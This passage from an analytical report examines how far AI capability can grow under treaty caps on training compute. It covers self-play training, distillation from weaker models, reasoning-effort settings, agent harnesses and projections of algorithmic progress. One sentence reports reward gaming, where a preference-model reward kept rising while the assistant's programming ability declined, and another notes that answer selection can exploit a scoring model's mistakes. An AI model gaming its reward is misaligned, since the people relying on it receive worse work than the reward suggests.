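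| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model, which trained without any collected questions, scored slightly higher than the best competing model of its size, which trained on 57,000 of them and scored 48.6. The 14-billion-parameter model started level with the 7-billion one but gained more, which suggests that the average starting score doesn't fully capture a base model's potential to improve.

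Learning to write better problems contributed little. In a test on the plain Qwen2.5-7B model, the full method raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8. Training the model only to solve problems, not to write them, still raised the average to 45.4.

That plain model is also useful evidence for the middle ceiling. Its pretraining took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP if Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens, as it did for the 32-billion-parameter version.

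### When no program can check the answer

Running Python can check answers only to problems about code. R-Zero, another self-play system, uses voting instead. One copy of the model, the Challenger, writes questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct. The system trains on questions of medium difficulty and penalises the Challenger for repeating questions.

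*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) extended self-play to open-ended tasks such as writing, where there is no single right answer to vote for. It added a third model, the Judge, to score answers. A fixed Judge soon limits progress because it can't reward improvements it doesn't detect, so the Judge has to learn as well.

Training the Judge on its own scores would reinforce its mistakes, so the researchers instead trained it on pairs of answers where they had reason to expect one to be better. The Solver's answers should be better than the Challenger's, because the Solver is trained to answer questions and the Challenger only to ask them. An answer that the models build by splitting a task into parts should be better than one the Solver writes in a single attempt.

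J-Zero beat earlier self-play methods by an average of 4.2 points on 11 tests with checkable answers and 8.0 points on three tests without them. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, whereas the earlier methods got worse after two. Qwen3-4B, one of the models Chu and colleagues trained, probably fits under the middle ceiling too, since its pretraining on 36 trillion tokens took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

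The method's "zero data" description needs a qualification, because the Judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing model trained to score answers. The loop therefore started with preferences that other people had trained into that model. The assumed order can also be wrong for some pairs, since a composed answer may repeat or contradict itself.

### Learning from oneself or from a weaker model

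Self-distillation uses copies of the same model as teacher and student, and gives the teacher extra information. Song and Zheng describe several versions. In one, the teacher sees a worked solution while the student sees only the question. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher grades each token, as in other on-policy distillation. Other versions give the teacher a demonstration or feedback on an earlier attempt.

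The extra information still needs a source, such as a person, a textbook or a program that reports an error, but that source doesn't have to be a larger model.

A weaker model can also help a stronger one, though usually not through plain imitation. When Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to match a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, the larger model's AIME 2024 score fell from 56.7 to about 50. It picked up the smaller model's limitations along with its skills.

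The researchers then transferred only what reinforcement learning had changed in the small model. For each token in the larger model's own answers, they calculated:

log(probability after reinforcement learning / probability before it)

Both probabilities come from the small model. If training raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward for that token is log 2, or about +0.69, and if training halved the probability, the reward is about −0.69. A separate penalty keeps the larger model close to its original behaviour.

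| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, using the small model's signal | 48.3 | 58.3 |
| R1-Distill-7B, using the small model's signal | 56.7 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, using the small model's signal | 72.5 | 77.6 |

The last two models were already better than the trained small model and still improved. The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took four hours on eight A100 chips, or about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. This excludes the small model's own training. Under a cap on post-training compute, a developer could experiment on a small model and use very little of the larger model's allowance.

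R1-Distill-7B and the small model had both already learned from a stronger teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The experiment shows that a weak model's training can be reused, but nobody yet knows how much a family of models could improve this way if it started from a base model that had never been trained on a reasoning model's outputs.

### New ability or better odds

Reinforcement learning could raise scores without teaching a model to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it within k is:

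1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (its pass@256). Raising that success rate to 60 per cent would greatly improve the model's score on a single attempt but would only raise its pass@256 from 92 to nearly 100 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the one-attempt score from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

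Lucky guesses don't explain the result. The researchers read the base model's answers to 25 very hard problems from a school maths set and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same trend. A model distilled from R1, by contrast, beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was given.

Most of these training runs were small, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones would do better. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which longer, carefully controlled training let models solve problems they could not solve before.

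Their own experiment shows that a model may need little outside help. They sampled each problem 256 times to find those that a model could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. They picked 20 of these, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions, and continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models', whereas reinforcement learning alone had lowered it by half a point. The method uses a teacher, but three rounds require only 60 solutions, few enough for human mathematicians to write.

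Some reported gains are partly artefacts. When researchers trained Qwen maths models with random rewards in 2025, the models' scores still rose by a large fraction of the gain from correct rewards, while Llama models gained little. The training seems to have brought out habits that the Qwen models had picked up in pretraining. Llama also gained much less than Qwen in *Absolute Zero*. Most of the studies in this debate used Qwen models, so their results may not carry over well to other models. R1-Zero is stronger evidence in this respect because it started from a different base model.

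For a user who asks a question once, the chance of getting a correct answer on that try matters most. Greater accuracy at each step can also let a model finish long tasks that it almost never could before. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would finish about once in 38,000 attempts, so even 256 tries would almost never be enough. At 99 per cent a step, it would finish 37 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues tested mostly short, self-contained problems, where this effect would be hard to see.

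The evidence favours a middle position: short training runs mostly make existing skills more reliable, and longer or better-targeted ones can sometimes go further.

### What stops the loop

If the model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has no correct answer to reward. With R1-Zero's 16 answers per question, a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 15 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer. If it succeeds once in 1,000, the chance is 1.6 per cent. Pretraining largely determines which problems the model can sometimes solve at the start, which may be why DeepSeek's two smallest models failed. Training on easier problems can help the model solve harder ones, but only if the skills carry over.

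Loss of variety is a separate obstacle. Training strengthens the approaches that already succeed most often, and rare ones can disappear before they produce useful results. Yue and colleagues tried to restore variety by making the trained models choose tokens more randomly, which helped slightly but did not bring them back to their base models' level. A base model whose training text covers many ways of approaching a problem gives later training more approaches to build on, though it also has more variety to lose.

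Data that a model writes for itself can become less accurate over successive rounds of training. If the model gives the right answer to a question 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, majority voting treats the wrong answer as correct, and training makes it more common. The next round then starts from a worse model. This may partly explain why the performance of the earlier self-play methods declined after two rounds. Voting works only where pretraining has already made the right answer the most likely one.

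A Python interpreter prevents that kind of drift because it doesn't share the model's mistakes. But it can't check whether the problems are worth solving, so a model could keep writing correct puzzles about lists of numbers and learn little that helps anyone.

The gains from more training also appear to shrink quickly. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* estimates from OpenAI's published results that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning at answer time. After V3's pretraining, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would leave room for 50 to 400 runs the size of R1-Zero's. On Ord's figures, using all of that compute for reinforcement learning would only match the gain from about 7 to 20 times as much reasoning. The draft treaty's separate cap on post-training would leave far less room.

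Most of an assistant's tasks have no known correct answer to check against, and this is the hardest limit to remove. When DeepSeek used a model of human preferences to reward helpful answers, the reward kept rising while the assistant got worse at programming contests. The company therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. A language model can reliably compare a short answer with a known one, but DeepSeek found this much less suitable for long pieces of writing.

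Checking work in progress was difficult too. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but it was hard to define a step and harder to tell whether one was right. It also tried the kind of tree search that helped computers master Go. But text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a model to judge unfinished answers well enough to guide the search.

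J-Zero's improving Judge is one way forward, but its ability to tell a good report from a merely persuasive one still depends on what the models learned before self-play began. For such tasks, developers would still rely on human examples, human judgement and what the base model learned in pretraining.

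## Qwen3.8-27B at low and high effort: longer reasoning and tools after training

A limit on training compute doesn't limit how much computation a trained model uses on each answer. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, one of the best models of its size when it came out in August 2026, lets users adjust that amount by turning its written reasoning off or setting it to low, medium or extra high effort. The parameters are the same at every setting, so switching between them involves no training. A user in the Hugging Face discussion *Update chat_template.jinja*, opened by edwardyoon79, reports that the setting seems to work by adding a sentence about effort to the prompt.

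Artificial Analysis ran version 5.0.2 of its index at all four settings. The scores, times and costs below come from its *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, and the token counts come from its page on Qwen3.8-27B.

| Reasoning effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 37.5 million | 12.8 | $4.63 |
| Low | 16 | 77.3 million | 19.1 | $1.91 |
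| Medium | 18 | 89.3 million | 22.9 | $2.51 |
| Extra high | 20 | 128 million | 27.3 | $3.53 |

Low effort scores six points more than no reasoning and costs $2.72 less per task. Going from low to medium effort adds two points for another $0.60 per task, or $0.30 a point. The next two points cost $0.51 each, and the additional output tokens needed per point roughly triple, from 6 million to 19 million.

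That odd result arises because many tasks in the index take an agent many turns, up to 500 in one test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On each turn, the model has to process the earlier ones again. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.8-27B wrote 128 million tokens at extra high effort but read 9.87 billion. At Alibaba's prices, the writing cost $384, and the reading would have cost $987 even if every token had qualified for the 80 per cent discount on text the system had already stored. Reasoning can therefore save money when it reduces the number of turns. Alibaba's model card warns that too little analysis can cause failures and repeated retries, which probably explain the high cost without reasoning.

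The cost of each added point also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Kimi K3* lists scores of 20, 26, 28 and 34 for the four settings on the older version 4.3.2, where extra high effort was the cheapest at $1.01 a task. In Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*, which uses version 4.1.1, the score rose by one point from low to medium effort and by eight from medium to extra high. The gains from more reasoning therefore do not always shrink over this range.

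The highest effort setting is often unnecessary for everyday requests. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) asked the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. At extra high effort, it wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning and took 21 minutes on a home machine. The drawing was clearly better than the one it made in 137 seconds without reasoning, but Willison did not think it was worth the wait. A request for a plain circle produced an elaborate animation. Reasoning mattered more when Willison asked for a small web tool to draw boxes on photographs. The tool made with reasoning worked, but the one made without it put the boxes in the wrong places.

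### Longer reasoning, more attempts and tools

Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses to answer. There are three ways to use more of it. The model can reason at greater length, working in sequence so that it can break a problem into parts and correct earlier steps. In repeated sampling, the model writes many separate attempts in parallel, and a selection method picks one, such as a majority vote, a program that runs tests, or a second model trained to score answers. The model can also use tools over many turns. With a code interpreter, Qwen3.8-27B's score on BabyVision, a test of visual reasoning, rises from 65.7 to 85.6 per cent in Alibaba's own tests.

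Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared longer reasoning with voting among parallel attempts on a 32-billion-parameter model solving competition maths. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens for the same accuracy, but voting could reach that accuracy 1.6 times as fast.

Repeated sampling also changes which model a developer should train. At two operations per parameter, 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token of the answer allow one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters or ten attempts by a model with 7 billion. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted formulas to 106 small models and found that, for a fixed amount of sampling compute, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A developer at its limit on training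 compute whose users want many attempts might therefore keep overtraining small models instead of returning to larger ones. However, Roberts and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, and all their models had fewer than a billion parameters.

### When a small model matched one 14 times larger

The best-known comparison of training and inference compute predates the first reasoning models. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 either to revise its own answers or to score the steps of a solution. They compared it on the MATH benchmark with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once.

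To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total compute for training and answering. If the larger model has M times as many parameters and both train on the same text, the smaller one can multiply its inference compute by:

M + 3 × (D_pretrain / D_inference) × (M − 1)

D_pretrain is the number of training tokens, and D_inference is the number of tokens the larger model will write over its working life. The 3 appears because training takes six operations per parameter per token and writing takes two. With M = 14, the three cases they tried work out as follows:

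| Tokens written per training token | Extra inference compute for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258-fold |
| 0.79 | 63-fold |
| 22 | 16-fold |

When the models generated little text, the compute saved on training allowed hundreds of times more inference, and the small model did better on easy and medium questions. When they generated a lot, it still did better on easy questions but did worse on hard ones. Extra inference helped very little on the hardest questions at any budget. The larger model could presumably also have improved with longer reasoning, so the test favoured the smaller one.

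How a developer uses inference compute also matters. Snell and colleagues found that revising one answer worked best on easy questions, where the first attempt was usually nearly right, while hard questions needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they matched the performance of the usual approach, which picks the best of many attempts, using as little as a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the compute needed to estimate how hard each question was.

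If a legal limit on training compute prevents a developer from training the larger model, using more inference to match it would be useful even if that cost more than training. The hardest questions then matter most, because the small model could not catch up on those.

### The software around the model

An agent needs software, called a harness or scaffold, that runs its commands, shows it the results and manages what it remembers. For older models, the choice of harness made a large difference. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, GPT-4o scored between 23.2 and 38.8 per cent depending on the harness, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). *ReCreate* (2026) compared five harnesses for GPT-4o on 300 similar bugs. GPT-4o solved 147 with the best harness, 184 with at least one of the five, and only 52 with all five,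 so some of its failures were due to the harness rather than the model.

Newer models depend less on the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling on 642 programming tasks with three harnesses. The harness explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7 per cent for the model and 32 per cent for the task. It affected cost more, since Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model completed a software task under every harness, but doing so cost 139 times as much with the most expensive harness as with the cheapest. This figure comes from a single task and may be unusual.

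Adding software around a model doesn't always improve its performance. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which long-term memory raised a coding agent's score by 5.6 points and better tools raised it by 3.3, while a rewritten system prompt lowered it by 2.3. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) found that a harness limited to ten steps cut a 32-billion-parameter model's score on writing missing pieces of code from 66.6 to 39.6 per cent. With 75 steps, the model scored 63.5. The same harness raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 5.9 to 24.5.

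Good software and search can make a small model much more capable. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a coding agent built on Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose pretraining fits within a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The agent solved 63.5 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, and 71.2 per cent with a guided search at answer time. OpenAI's much larger o3 scored 58.4 per cent in the same comparison, without such a search. But the agent was also trained further for this kind of task, so o3 could still be the better general assistant.

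### The exchange rate and where it stops

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a project for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated how much inference makes up for less training. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. These counts differ by a factor of 14, although Ruiloba Portilla reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25.

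The ratio in operations is probably lower than the ratio in tokens, because smaller models use less computation per token. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters, so writing 14 times as many tokens would take about 4.5 times as many operations. Real models don't follow that rule closely, and Ruiloba Portilla had few models to compare.

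Toby Ord gives a rule of thumb in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, using 100 times as much inference compute improves a model as much as using 10^1.4, or 25, times as much pretraining compute. Using 10,000 times as much inference compute would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform as well as one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

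The rule is unlikely to hold that far for an ordinary model. Ord notes that many methods reach a plateau where more inference adds nothing. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores flattened in every half-year period, and models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget. Still, the plateau has been moving to higher inference budgets, and on most of the tests the best-scoring model's token use rose over time. OpenAI's o3 kept improving on a set of reasoning puzzles with 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model used. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis leaves out repeated sampling, which could push the plateau further where a program can check the answers.

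### Tasks where thinking longer helps least

Extra attempts and reinforcement learning both work best where something reliable can check the answers. Elsewhere the judge is usually another model, which makes mistakes. Snell and colleagues found that when a scoring model was trained on another model's solutions, even choosing the highest-scoring attempt could exploit the scoring model's mistakes. A theoretical analysis, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), concludes that more inference beats more training only when the judge is good and the task is easy enough.

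Errors can accumulate over long tasks. At extra high effort, Qwen3.8-27B scores 79.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but 5.6 per cent on the newer version 4.1 and 0.5 per cent on a version of scientific research tasks. These newer tests are harder in several ways, so length may not be the main cause of the lower scores, but the model is clearly not dependable on them even at high effort.

An agent can recover from mistakes if it notices them. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, testing the code after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of success. Small models often fail to use such feedback, but training can help. Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents*, gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model a harness that tracked its situation and warned it when it repeated useless actions. Adding the harness to ordinary distillation raised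 the success rate on simulated household tasks only from 43.1 to 43.5 per cent. Training the model specifically to act on the harness's information raised it to 57.4 per cent, and the model got stuck in fewer loops.

Thinking longer cannot recover a fact that the model never stored. Snell and colleagues tested on mathematics because they expected inference compute to help most where a model already has the basic knowledge and the difficulty is drawing conclusions from it. Consistent with this, Qwen3.8-27B at its highest effort correctly answers 90.5 per cent of the science questions in GPQA Diamond but only 17.3 per cent of the factual questions in AA-Omniscience. A model can also use inference compute to look up facts it doesn't know.

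### Substitute or multiplier

On tasks a small model can solve, inference compute substitutes for training compute. The larger model already scores close to the maximum, so the smaller one can catch up by reasoning longer or trying again.

On harder tasks, longer reasoning and search seem to help stronger models more. The guided search in *SWE-TRACE* added 7.7 points to the 30-billion-parameter model and 1.8 to the 4-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much from each increase in reasoning on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. But the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of using tools in conversations with customers. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder tests, though this rests on one pair of models.

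If inference compute could fully substitute for training compute, a legal limit on training would only make capable assistants more expensive to run. If inference instead multiplies the ability gained in training, the limit also lowers the highest level an assistant can reach, however long it reasons. On checkable problems, the evidence fits substitution across a tenfold or perhaps hundredfold difference in training compute, and multiplication beyond that.

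### Inference capacity under a training ceiling

A company with 100,000 chips can finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in hours. If training runs were capped at that size, the company could use nearly all its remaining compute that year for inference, which means running the trained model to produce answers. Without a cap, a developer who wants the most performance for the least compute should divide it roughly equally between training and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Under the cap, high enough demand would make that balance impossible, and any further growth in compute would go to inference.

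Falling prices would have the same effect. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis index has fallen about 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Part of that fall came from better models, and a strict treaty would slow their improvement, but cheaper chips would also lower the cost. By Ord's rule, each tenfold fall in token prices lets users buy the equivalent of five times as much pretraining for the same money, until the model reaches its plateau.

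Total computing capacity would still limit how many people benefit. If each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes this point about new models generally. The highest effort would therefore go first to the users and problems that could justify the extra compute.

A law could also limit inference, but enforcing a limit on compute per answer would mean checking how people use a model, which is much harder than checking how a developer trained it. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. Limiting the total number of chips would be simpler and would restrict both training and inference.

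Developers can also use extra inference to produce training data. They can have a model reason at length, train a successor to give the best answers directly, then repeat the process with the successor. DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go by imitating the results of its own searches. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that companies are running such a loop with assistants, but the loop is easier to run when reasoning takes less compute. The draft treaty seems to count only the operations that adjust parameters. Under such a law, only the short training step would count toward the limit, and developers could use any amount of compute for the reasoning.

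## Projections for ceilings of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP

Under a ceiling, training runs stay the same size while better methods get more out of each operation. The simplest projection multiplies the two:

effective compute = ceiling × r^t

If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, a run of C FLOP carried out t years after the ceiling took effect is equivalent to C × r^t FLOP with the original methods. For example, if efficiency triples every year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after five years is equivalent to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with the original methods. Closing a G-fold gap in effective compute takes log G / log r years.

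Three rates of algorithmic progress span most of the evidence. The slowest is Forethought's figure for models held at a small fixed scale. At that rate, the compute needed halves every 13 months, so a tenfold gain takes 3.6 years. The middle rate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, is a threefold gain each year, so a tenfold gain takes 2.1 years. The fastest is a tenfold gain each year, a guess that Anson Ho gave for Epoch AI.

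The table shows how many years it would take before a capped run could match a run of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP that used the best methods available when the ceiling began. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 3 was trained with that much compute.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Gap to close | Halving every 13 months | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | Research stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 4,600-fold | 13.2 years | 7.7 years | 3.7 years | Never |
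| 10^24 | 460-fold | 9.6 years | 5.6 years | 2.7 years | Never |
| 10^25 | 46-fold | 6.0 years | 3.5 years | 1.7 years | Never |

The largest runs of late 2026 are closer to 10^27 FLOP. Matching one of those takes 1.2 years longer at the slow rate, 0.7 years longer at the middle rate and four months longer at the fast rate. The answer "never" assumes that developers already use the best known methods when research stops. Developers who don't could still improve for a while by copying those who do.

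These times also assume that nobody trains above the ceiling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that the largest training runs will be roughly 3,000 times larger by 2030 if they keep growing fivefold a year. If one country did not adopt the law and continued at that pace, its models would get further ahead each year, even if everyone had the same methods.

Barnett points out that a government trying to keep AI capability constant would have to keep lowering the ceiling. If efficiency tripled each year, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall after 4.2 years to 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the draft treaty requires no oversight.

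### Where each ceiling starts

Google's Gemma 3 4B gives a rough starting point for the 10^23 FLOP ceiling. It is good at competition maths but scores only 31 per cent on GPQA Diamond, little better than guessing. The 2.3-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model scores 43 per cent, and it would also fall under this ceiling if Google trained it on fewer than 7.2 trillion tokens.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B is the safest example for the 10^24 FLOP ceiling, and its July 2025 version scores 71 per cent on the same test. Qwen4-35B-A3B is newer and probably fits too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the documented example for the 10^25 FLOP ceiling, but GLM-5.3 is probably the stronger model under that limit.

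Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B were both trained with the help of larger models. Their capabilities therefore show what is possible under a ceiling when developers may use teacher models whose training compute exceeds it. Under a stricter law that barred such teachers, the projections would start from a lower level of capability.

### What a tenfold gain buys

The capability scale of Ho and colleagues can be used to convert effective compute into a measure of what an assistant can do. A run the size of Grok 3 uses about 460 times as much compute as a run of 10^24 FLOP, which adds about 1.03 units on this scale. That is about the difference between GPT-4, which scores 1.60, and GPT-5, which scores 2.65.

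At Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.3 units a year for fixed compute, closing that gap would take 3.4 years. Across their uncertainty range, it would take between two and ten years.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares the gain with differences between people. Its guess is that a tenfold software gain raises ability by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession and also allows three times as many copies of the model to run, each 1.25 times as fast. In a profession of 2 million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone two above ranks 50,000th, and someone three above ranks 2,700th. A 460-fold gain would add about 3.2 standard deviations, enough to move a median professional to around 1,400th place, and would let the developer run about 19 times as many copies at nearly twice the speed.

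The evidence for this is thin. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT and 1.9 on a calculus exam, and Redwood Research estimates that it used 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about one standard deviation better than the previous model at contest programming and mathematics. Comparisons with human brain size and with the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggest larger gains, of two to six standard deviations. Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative and focuses mainly on AI that already matches top human researchers, so the figures are even less reliable for small assistants.

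### How long a task a capped model could finish

METR's time horizon is a more practical measure. It is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) projects how the time horizon would grow if compute growth slowed.

In their model, the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and better algorithms come from experiments that also use compute. Ideas get harder to find as methods improve. After a short adjustment, this gives:

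growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + ρ × growth of experiment compute)

γ says how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and ρ how much algorithms improve when experiments grow. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

The model predicts that, within a family of AI models built with the same methods, the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation within the families. The trend flattened at the highest levels of compute, perhaps because Meta trained its larger models on the same amount of text as its smaller ones. Adjusting for that raised the figure to 94.9 per cent. The researchers don't regard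 two families as decisive, and they inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores.

They found a slope, γ, of about 0.454. A tenfold gain in effective compute therefore multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.454, or 2.8. Ho and colleagues' scale implies a factor of about 4.

The forecasts concern a slowdown in compute growth, which is milder than a ceiling. They use OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that slowdown, models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Targets with longer tasks or higher reliability are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening at the top is real, the delays grow, and the one for week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability rises from two years to seven.

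A ceiling sets the first term in the equation to zero. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for ρ at OpenAI. If experiment compute kept growing as before, the time horizon would still grow at 0.95/1.95, or 49 per cent, of its old rate. Continued growth in experiment compute is plausible under a ceiling on each run, since companies would have plenty of chips left for experiments. If the law also froze experiment compute, the time horizon's growth rate would fall towards zero.

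The next table compares several ways of estimating progress at fixed training compute. METR's trend since 2023 is a doubling every 131 days (4.3 months), but training compute was growing over that period.

| Basis for the estimate | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Slope of 0.454, compute needed halves every 13 months | 29 months |
| Slope of 0.454, threefold efficiency gain a year | 17 months |
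| Slope of 0.454, tenfold efficiency gain a year | 8 months |
| Software's share of recent growth (46 per cent) | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues' 0.3 units a year | 7.5 months |

Tadepalli uses the 46 per cent share, with a range of 31 to 71 per cent. In all but the slowest estimate, the time horizon at least doubles every year and a half.

The slope also predicts how far behind capped models should start. With the same methods, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP should have a time horizon about 8 times shorter than one trained with 10^27, and a model trained with 10^24 about 23 times shorter. Actual models do better than this predicts. GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models by six or seven months on cyber tasks, which is about a threefold difference in time horizon at the recent pace of growth in METR's measurements. Cyber tasks are only one area, and learning from larger models could explain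 part of the discrepancy.

### Teachers, research and inference

Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, developers would take 5.6 years to match a training run of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This assumes that efficiency triples each year, that developers have no teacher model trained above the ceiling, and that the model uses an ordinary amount of compute to answer. The table shows the effect of changing one of these assumptions at a time.

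| Change | Years to match |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| Existing larger teachers allowed (fourfold saving) | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much inference per answer | 2.6 |
| Slower research (halving every 13 months) | 9.6 |
| Faster research (tenfold a year) | 2.7 |
| No research | Never |
| Ceiling of 10^23 instead | 7.7 |
| Ceiling of 10^25 instead | 3.5 |

The fourfold saving from a teacher is illustrative, chosen to match Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving. The saving could be much larger on narrow tasks. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the compute. A saving that large would cut the 5.6 years to 2.4, but evidence from modern assistants doesn't support it across all tasks.

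The inference figure uses the 25-fold gain from Ord's rule of thumb. It compares a capped model that reasons for a long time with a larger one that answers normally. If the larger model also reasons for a long time, most of the capped model's advantage disappears.

Whether research continues matters most over the life of a treaty, because research keeps adding to the gain, while a teacher or a larger inference budget brings the date forward only once. In the first year, however, research contributes the least, with a factor of 3 compared with 4 from the teacher and 25 from the extra inference. Research overtakes the inference gain after 2.9 years, and the combined gain from the teacher and the extra inference after 4.2 years.

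Even a perfect ban on research would leave some room for improvement. If the gains from using a teacher model and 100 times the inference compute multiplied in full, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would perform like one of 10^26. That would still fall short of the target, and performance would not improve further.

A law could also limit the total compute a company uses, which would slow research without banning it. The LessWrong post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of its compute for experiments, automated researchers and training would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. Part of that slowdown comes from the cut in training compute, so the estimate overstates how much a limit on experiments would slow progress beyond the effect of a training ceiling. Barnett's catalogue of past innovations also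 points to a smaller effect.

### Checking the method

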